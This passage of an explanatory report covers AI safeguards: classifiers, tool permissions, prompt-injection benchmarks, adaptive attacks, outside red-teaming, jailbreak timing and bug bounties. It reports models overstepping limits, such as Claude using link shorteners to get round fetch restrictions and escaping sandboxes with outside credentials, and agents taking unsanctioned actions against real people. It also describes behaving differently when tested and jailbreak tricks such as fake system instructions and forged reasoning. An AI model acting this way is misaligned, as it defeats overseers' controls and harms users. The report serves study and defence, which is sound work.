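The cost saving is large and clear. The gain in strength is less certain because the production version received the fewest attempts. If it were no better than the two-stage design, testers would be expected to find about 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the older design, that chance would be about 12%. Both percentages treat the attempts as independent, which they are not. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version,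 and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage design that produced nearly fully detailed answers to every question. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

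The classifiers can also make successful attacks less useful, which a count of flaws doesn't show. To escape them, attackers often have to disguise the question so heavily that the model reasons badly. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone planning a poisoning gains much less from such answers if they can't tell which are right. The gap between the two disguises also suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

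All of this concerns weapons, where few people have a legitimate need for the blocked details. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders ask every day for the same things attackers want. A cybersecurity classifier might not be able to match the 0.05% refusal rate for weapons.

### Limits on tools and permissions

Refusals and classifiers both depend on assessing text correctly. A limit on permissions, such as withholding the tool for sending mail, still works when that assessment is wrong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a stricter version from Microsoft that uses information-flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks certain actions once untrusted material could have influenced them. Such a rule applies however the attacker words the text. It also blocks some useful actions, such as paying an invoice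 when a supplier requests it by email.

Limits also cover only the routes that somebody thought of. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around restrictions on its tool for fetching web pages. In others, it worked around a barrier to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders cannot check this claim because it withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

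Training can make a model less likely to look for such gaps. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the share of scenarios in which a model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox fell within about five months, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

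### Reading the logs afterwards

Some misuse shows up only over time, such as when a person splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking questions. Companies therefore search past conversations and ban accounts, but the number of bans depends on how hard a company looks as well as how much misuse there is.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude assess many conversations right after it replies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On Fable 5 these assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure agreement with another classifier, which also misses some cases.

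If those rates applied to the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, the system would flag about 780 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. No team could read them all, so reviewers would have to rely on the priority ratings to choose which to read. Users also lose some privacy, because Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

The assessments don't block anything, because the user already has the answer by the time a reviewer sees the conversation. A banned user may also return under another name. Reviewing conversations afterward works best against people who need the model repeatedly.

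### Prompt-injection rates in system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on their tests of it. Anthropic's cards give the most detailed figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat notes that the card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike others, breaks down the results by the kind of environment the model works in.

The July 2026 card for Opus 5 uses a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and with UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test advanced AI. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios, in which models write code, use tools or operate a computer through its screen, and a collection of 1,130 widely applicable attacks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for rival models. The table also includes two older Claude models from earlier tests, with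 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The last column gives the prediction from the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which assumes that every attempt is independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
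| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |

Because an attacker can keep trying, a company that quotes only the success rate for one attempt makes its product look safer than it is. The measured rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5% after one attempt and about 10% after ten. It is still 10% after a hundred, because the attack never works in the other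 nine scenarios. An average of 5% may therefore hide a scenario in which repeated attacks almost always succeed, and a business would want to know whether it plans to use the product in that scenario.

The environment makes a large difference. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. When the same model operated a screen, added safeguards only lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

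Newer models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though that result is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar cases. Opus 5.5, from September, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card. Cheaper models also seem to be catching up. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a marked improvement in Haiku 5.5.

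Comparisons between companies need more caution. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has only a short section on injection, as Willison (2026) notes. The figures for the model's three versions (20% for Sol, the strongest, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the others) come from a competitor's card, as does the 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best result for a model from outside Anthropic. The Gray Swan test that included Opus 4.5 found attack success rates as high as 92% among rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both now superseded. Outside bodies were involved in the 2026 benchmark, which makes it more credible, but Anthropic helped to design it and Anthropic's models came first.

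### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can study a product and change tactics, which a test built from known attacks doesn't capture. On the 2026 benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. When Gray Swan's automated attacker adapted its attempts to the model in a coding environment, 7.03% succeeded without added safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

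*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used software that repeatedly revised each attack based on what worked, and ran a contest in which more than 500 people also tried to break the defences. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

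No type of defence tested held up. Attackers' success rate against two methods that reword the prompt to emphasise the user's real task rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. One of these methods was spotlighting, which marks off trusted from untrusted text and which PYMNTS lists among Microsoft's protections. Against a model trained to resist injection, attackers' success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a sample of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants between them succeeded in every scenario.

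Nasr and colleagues' tests favoured the attackers. Their attack software had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, received a rating of how suspicious each attempt looked. Several of the defences they tested were academic prototypes or small classifiers, and they did not test Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma's and Cunningham's red-teamers could also adapt their attacks, so those results are much stronger evidence than a score on a fixed set of attacks.

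Developers reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argues that classifiers make jailbreaking very difficult, that other layers limit the damage, and that the company and its partners can try to find the serious jailbreaks first. Boris Cherny of Anthropic has claimed that a well-trained model, injection detectors and a restricted mode in its coding tool together bring successful injections to "~0", as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*.

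Layers of safeguards help more when they miss different attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten for unrelated reasons, one in a thousand gets through all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. Cunningham and colleagues, however, got better results from pairing a classifier with a detector that reads the model's internal activity than from pairing two ordinary classifiers, because the classifier and the detector made less similar mistakes. Permissions differ even more from a classifier, which is a good reason to combine the two.

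The two sides also measure different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken and deliberately set aside how hard that is, while the developers' argument rests on difficulty. Difficulty matters a lot when an attacker needs many correct answers in a row, as in making a weapon, and when the company is watching and can respond between attempts. It matters less when a single success is enough and the attacker can practise on his own account before emailing the target. After 6,000 injection attempts against one system had failed, Willison accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

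## What do outside testers find that developers miss?

Outside testers still find ways through safeguards that developers have tested themselves. Some work for governments and can see parts of a system that customers can't, while others have only an ordinary account. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what access they had, how long they spent and who paid them.

### Who the testers are

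In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre sorts testers by their distance from the developer. The company's own staff are closest and have the deepest access. Outsiders who work with the company come next, including UK AISI and the experts in OpenAI's red-teaming network. Users, journalists and independent hackers are furthest away, with the least access but the most independence. There are also far more of them. Longpre estimates that about a billion people use general-purpose AI, in tens of languages, and doubts that any company's testers speak all of them fluently.

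| Testers | What they can reach | Time | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Prototypes, models without safeguards, sometimes the monitors' reasoning | Weeks to months | Summaries, without details of the attacks |
| Contracted firms and experts | Usually a version of the product before release | Days or weeks | Often only what the developer reports |
| Open contests | Models in simulated workplaces | About a month | Overall results and sample attacks |
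| Independent researchers | The product on sale | As long as they like | Whatever they publish, usually after a fix |

### Two institutes and ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses the web, runs code and connects to its user's other applications. CAISI had early access and kept attacking the product after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found.

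The CAISI team discovered two conventional software vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. They seemed useless to an attacker at first because other security measures blocked their use. The team then combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

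A security engineer might have dismissed the two bugs as harmless, and someone testing only prompts would probably never have found them. CAISI succeeded because its team knew both fields. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave it models with some safeguards removed, the company's internal policies, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of this access, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without it.

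OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, over four rounds of attacks and repairs, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven. By September, the work had also covered GPT-5 and had produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports in total. Some concerned gaps between components, where harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the jailbreak was finished.

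Contracted testers had less time and found less. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing over two weeks and found three ways past some, but not all, layers of protection. It warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Separately, 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed those or decided on review that the content was allowed.

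These figures come mostly from OpenAI, which does not say how many flaws its own staff found over the same months, so readers cannot tell what share the company would have missed. But UK AISI still found universal attacks after OpenAI had built its safeguards, and CAISI was probing a product that OpenAI had judged ready to test or sell.

Outsiders also check a developer's claims about how a model behaves when nobody attacks it. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models did. Both can be true, since a model can improve overall and still get worse in one respect, but a buyer who read only OpenAI's summary could have missed the exception.

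### How long a universal jailbreak takes

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading system using an attack that was already public. A system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

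In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says the time his team needs is a "pretty rough metric" and that the team is working on better ones.

| Comparison | Quickest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, attacked for other harmful content and for biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
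| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

A developer can therefore truthfully call a model hard to jailbreak even when someone has posted an easy jailbreak for it. The developer may have tested biology, where it focused most of its effort, while the posted jailbreak concerned insults or scams. Davies attributes the progress in resisting jailbreaks to this targeted investment, since more capable models have been only slightly harder to attack.

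In April 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that the researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model worked as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Davies gave a much shorter time, ten minutes, for one earlier model outside biology, although the models and the requests were different. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

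Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It reported that outside and internal teams, including UK AISI and the US government, had attacked the model's cybersecurity safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, which disputes the order to withdraw the model, repeats this claim and adds that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

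### What a crowd finds

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a medical assistant had to keep patients' records from other patients. In another, a shopping agent had information that its customer was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. Software judged each attempt first, and government experts settled appeals.

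The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' headline rate is 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, each of which can include several attempts. By that measure, attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and instructions hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time. These two rates are not a controlled comparison, because the two kinds of attack were not spread evenly over the scenarios.

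Every model eventually broke its rules in every scenario. The organisers then collected up to five good attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. They ended up with 4,700 of a possible 4,840, so nearly every pairing had produced several. When they ran these attacks on 19 models, a single attempt caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and for most models, ten attempts caused violations in almost all scenarios. These high rates are less surprising because the attacks had already worked, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, failed too.

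Attacks also transferred from one model to another, especially from well-defended models to weaker ones and between models from the same company. One template with a blank for the harmful task worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in a third on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker can reuse such a template against products he has never studied. Common tricks included adding fake system instructions, imitating the model's private reasoning so that the model seemed to have already approved the request, and pretending that a new session had begun.

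All of the models in the contest are now old, and recent ones resist injection far better. The contest also used simulated tools, so contestants could not have discovered software bugs like the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new challenge on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Chief executive Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that when the first contest opened in September 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to do it.

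### Researchers with an ordinary account

Security firms that work without a developer's invitation tend to find flaws in the connections between a model and other software. For example, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) credits Radware with discovering ShadowLeak, the hidden-email attack on ChatGPT Deep Research. OpenAI had launched Deep Research in February 2025, about four months before it learned of the flaw.

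ChatGPT Agent had much more outside testing before its release, but another firm, Aurascape, still reported a flaw in it on 4 August 2025, 18 days after OpenAI published the system card. The flaw let users manipulate the temporary virtual machine running their own session and misuse the product. By Aurascape's account, it did not expose customer data, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks.

On 4 June 2026 the security firm Zenity told OpenAI about a more alarming attack, which it called AgentForger. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker gained an invisible agent with access to connectors the victim had already authorised. The agent followed instructions in emails whose subject line began with "TASK" and emailed back the results. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by 8 June.

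Like Aim Security, these firms sell protection against the kind of flaw they publicise, but OpenAI fixed all three flaws, which is good evidence that they were real. The number of flaws found is a poor guide to how many remain, because nobody publishes how many researchers looked and found nothing.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers work for *N* hours and find no universal jailbreak. If discoveries arrive at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none is exp(−*rN*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

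exp(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

A test that makes no discoveries in 1,000 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of one discovery every 333 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a test of that length cannot show it.

A public release can add many hours of testing. If 2,000 outsiders, about as many as entered Gray Swan's contest, spent ten hours each, they would test the model for 20,000 hours. The table shows what they could still find in that time after clean test results of different lengths. The first row uses FAR.AI's 40 hours without a complete bypass. The third uses the estimated 4,720 hours that contestants spent on the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers without getting full answers to all ten target questions.

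| Hours of testing with no success | Highest rate still plausible | Successes expected in 20,000 further hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | one per 13 hours | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 | one per 333 hours | 60 |
| 4,720 | one per 1,575 hours | 13 |
| 570,000 | one per 190,000 hours | 0.1 |

The last row shows that, to be 95% sure the outsiders have at most a 10% chance of finding anything, testers must work about 28 times as many hours as the outsiders will. No developer can do that for a popular product. Anthropic's "thousands of hours" on Fable 5 are good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but one could well still exist, as the company itself says.

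The estimate assumes that every hour of testing is equally effective. This is false, and the error can make the estimate too low or too high. If only 50 of the 1,000 hours came from people skilled enough to succeed, the result only rules out rates above about one discovery per 17 expert hours. But institute staff are better than most attackers and may have access to models without safeguards or to the monitors' reasoning. A thousand hours of their testing could find as much as many thousands of hours by the public, in which case the true risk after release would be much lower than the formula's upper limit.

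The number of people can also matter more than the number of hours. Suppose one person in a thousand has the knack for breaking a particular safeguard and would do it in a day. A team of 20 chosen at random has only a 2% chance of including such a person, however long it works, but 2,000 outsiders have an 86% chance. An open contest can find someone like the Melbourne lawyer, whom a company that recruits on qualifications might never invite.

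Publishing a working jailbreak also speeds up other attackers, who can copy it in minutes. Automation speeds them up too. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours people needed to find a jailbreak before such a tool existed is a poor guide to what attackers can do with it.

UK AISI's search times also support only rough comparisons. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, a single success after seven hours is compatible with an average search time from about 2 to 280 hours. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours probably reflects real progress, since the second system withstood the public attack that worked on the first, but the 40-fold difference is imprecise.

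### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, offer a way to use a thousand test questions to predict how a model will behave when customers ask a hundred million. An ordinary test runs each question once and records whether the model misbehaved. They instead measure each question's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the bad output. A model that refuses a question every time in a small test may still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Measuring these probabilities shows how close the model came to failing, even on questions where it appeared to pass.

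Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one question in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, says that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, after converting each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Their assumption leads to a simple power law:

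−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*).

They estimate *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest questions in the test and then extend the line to larger *n*. In an invented example, one question in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* falls from 6 to 4 as *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in *n* multiplies it by two-thirds again.

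| Number of questions (*n*) | −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

In the test, the model would almost certainly have refused even the riskiest question. But a million questions would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

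The team tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. It forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one comparison that used 900 questions to predict 90,000. The misses were often large, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

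Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked when no one was attacking the model. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how many would make a model choose a power-seeking or similarly undesirable answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

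A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten can show a developer that a failure will appear in the first week rather than never, but it is too rough to certify that a product is safe. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold, while the developer of a popular service may need to extrapolate a millionfold, where the forecast is hard to check. The forecast also depends on ten questions, which may be unrepresentative.

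The most serious limit of Jones and colleagues' method is that it assumes that customers' questions come from the same mix as the test questions and that attackers do not adapt. A new style of jailbreak from an outsider breaks both assumptions. The method can estimate how often known kinds of request will cause failures at scale, but a developer still needs people to come up with new kinds. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using questions from real traffic to estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk.

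### Limits on access, publication and independence

Developers give outside testers a more limited view of their models than the results sometimes suggest. FAR.AI's 40 hours would be one working week for one person. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5 thoroughly but could not confirm that the final fixes worked. Testing a prototype also reveals little about later changes. OpenAI says that ongoing partnerships can achieve more than single pre-launch tests.

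Outsiders often cannot publish what they know. Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI left the details of the prompt injection attacks on ChatGPT Agent out of its system card to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason while an attack still works, and because attacks can transfer between models, it may keep working elsewhere after one company has fixed it. It is a weaker reason to withhold success rates or how much time each group had. UK AISI wants to describe general trends rather than rank companies, so it does not name the systems behind its search times either, and customers cannot find out which product took ten minutes.

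Developers also choose or pay many of the testers. Gray Swan sells its services to the companies whose models its contestants attack, and those companies fund the prizes. Government institutes depend on voluntary agreements, so a company could in principle stop cooperating with an institute that embarrassed it. So far this has not stopped testers from publishing unfavorable results. The published results of the 2025 contest showed that every sponsor's models had failed, and UK AISI published its findings on GPT-5.5 and Astra. The greater danger may be that some flaws are never tested for, since the developer usually helps decide what to test. OpenAI supplied the requests for the GPT-5.5 test, for example.

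Developers have practical reasons for choosing their outside testers. Most volunteers don't know enough biology to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and a model without safeguards is dangerous to hand out. Independent researchers can avoid this selection by testing the public product, but they may risk a ban or a lawsuit if the developer hasn't promised them legal protection.

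Tests can also cause the kind of harm they are meant to detect. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of OpenAI models. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. According to its summary, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The next day, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its own tests. These incidents give developers a stronger reason to restrict their most capable models to testers with secure facilities, which would leave even fewer outsiders able to examine the models before release.

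## What do bug bounties for AI systems pay for, and do they work?

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a product that is on sale, and a bug bounty offers them money to report what they find. OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for clients, handles the reports. Bounties come from conventional software security, where a researcher can usually show an engineer the bug and the engineer can remove it. They work less well when the flaw is in how a model behaves.

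### From report to payment

In October 2026 the security firm Parameter told OpenAI that an attacker could read a ChatGPT user's private conversations by getting the user to open a link. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) describes the attack. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation as a web page. The researchers shared one containing a mathematical graph, which ChatGPT displayed with MathLive, another developer's software for typing formulas. MathLive's on-screen keyboard accepted messages from other browser windows without properly checking where they came from. The researchers used this flaw to run their own code in the session of anyone who opened the link. They could then list the victim's chats, send private ones to an outside server and take actions from the account.

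Parameter submitted its report on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced the attack, and on 21 October it raised the report's priority from P2 to P1. By 26 October the web versions of ChatGPT blocked the attack. Parameter published its findings two days later and received $5,000. It had tested only on its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. MathLive's developers also changed the keyboard's default settings, which should protect other products that use it.

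The fix came eight days after the report. It helped that the flaw was in an identifiable component and that OpenAI's engineers could see the attack work.

### When the company cannot reproduce the flaw

Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him what looked like another person's medical records. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) recounts how a reviewer closed his report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. He submitted a second report, which the reviewers treated as a duplicate, and then a third. OpenAI eventually reopened the case because a broader internal review had found a real technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". It fixed the problem, rated the report P1 and paid him $2,000.

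Uzonyi claims in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but he later acknowledges that OpenAI did not confirm this. The case therefore shows that a reviewer dismissed a report about a real and serious flaw. It doesn't establish that anyone's medical records leaked.

A language model can invent a convincing patient record, and an outsider can't tell it from a real one. Repeating the prompt may not help, because a leak could depend on what other users were doing at that moment. Uzonyi wants someone with access to the company's logs to check reports of leaked data before a reviewer closes them.

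Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take invented text for leaked data. In 2025 a researcher using OpenAI's transcription model received what seemed to be strangers' conversations, including a detailed financial report on a Kazakh company. After almost seven weeks without a reply from a person, the researcher published a warning. OpenAI then explained that the software had cut overlong audio to an empty query, and the model had made up text in response. The researcher accepted this and apologised. Someone at OpenAI with access to the logs could probably have worked this out in May.

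A real flaw can be hard to reproduce if it appears only some of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, a reviewer needs 29 attempts if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March 2026 for flaws that are not conventional security bugs, avoids most of this work by requiring hijacks of a user's agent to succeed at least half the time. But a short test measures that rate poorly. In ten tries, an attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

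*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high, because some attackers need only one success. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case. The essay also quotes a looser version of the rule, under which OpenAI accepts a less reliable attack if the result is serious and the researcher shows it was not a fluke. That version is more sensible, because an attack that works 5% of the time can be worse than one that works 60% of the time if retrying the first takes only another email, while retrying the second requires the victim to make a new mistake.

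Rating the flaw is also harder. Engineers can usually work out what access a web bug gives an attacker, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on what its user asks for next. Anthropic has proposed a separate severity scale for that reason. OpenAI starts with Bugcrowd's standard scale and adjusts the rating for likelihood and impact. It also promises credit to the first person whose report leads to a change in code or configuration. Who deserves credit is less clear when a report becomes one of many examples in the next round of training.

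### What the companies pay for

OpenAI runs three bounties with different scopes. The table compares them with Anthropic's standing programme for jailbreaks and Google's rewards for flaws in its AI products, as *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes them.

| Programme | What it rewards | Top reward before bonuses | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other services | $100,000 | Excluded |
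| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | $7,500 at launch | Excluded, with rare exceptions |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Answers to a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Universal ones only |
| Anthropic, model safety (private) | Detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Universal ones only |
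| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by an assistant, leaks of users' data, theft of a model's parameters | $20,000 | Excluded |

Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Google and Microsoft have both expanded their bug bounties to include AI. Google's program covers attacks such as a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI assistant do something the recipient didn't ask for.

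OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). In November 2026 it raised its rewards for more ordinary flaws. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

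Bonuses multiply these amounts. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. Researchers with a record of good reports also get a loyalty bonus. OpenAI's top figure implies that this is another 1.15 at the highest of the five levels:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

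Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that that figure is an illustration, not a payment anyone has received. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for finding a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base reward with all three bonuses. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an old feature and wrote an ordinary report would get at most $30,000.

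Parameter's attack was close to that example. Willison thought $5,000 might be too little for it. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) reports that Meta paid $10,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats with its assistant. OpenAI promised to make up the difference on rewards from the 30 days before the increase. Parameter submitted its report 15 days before it, so it should benefit.

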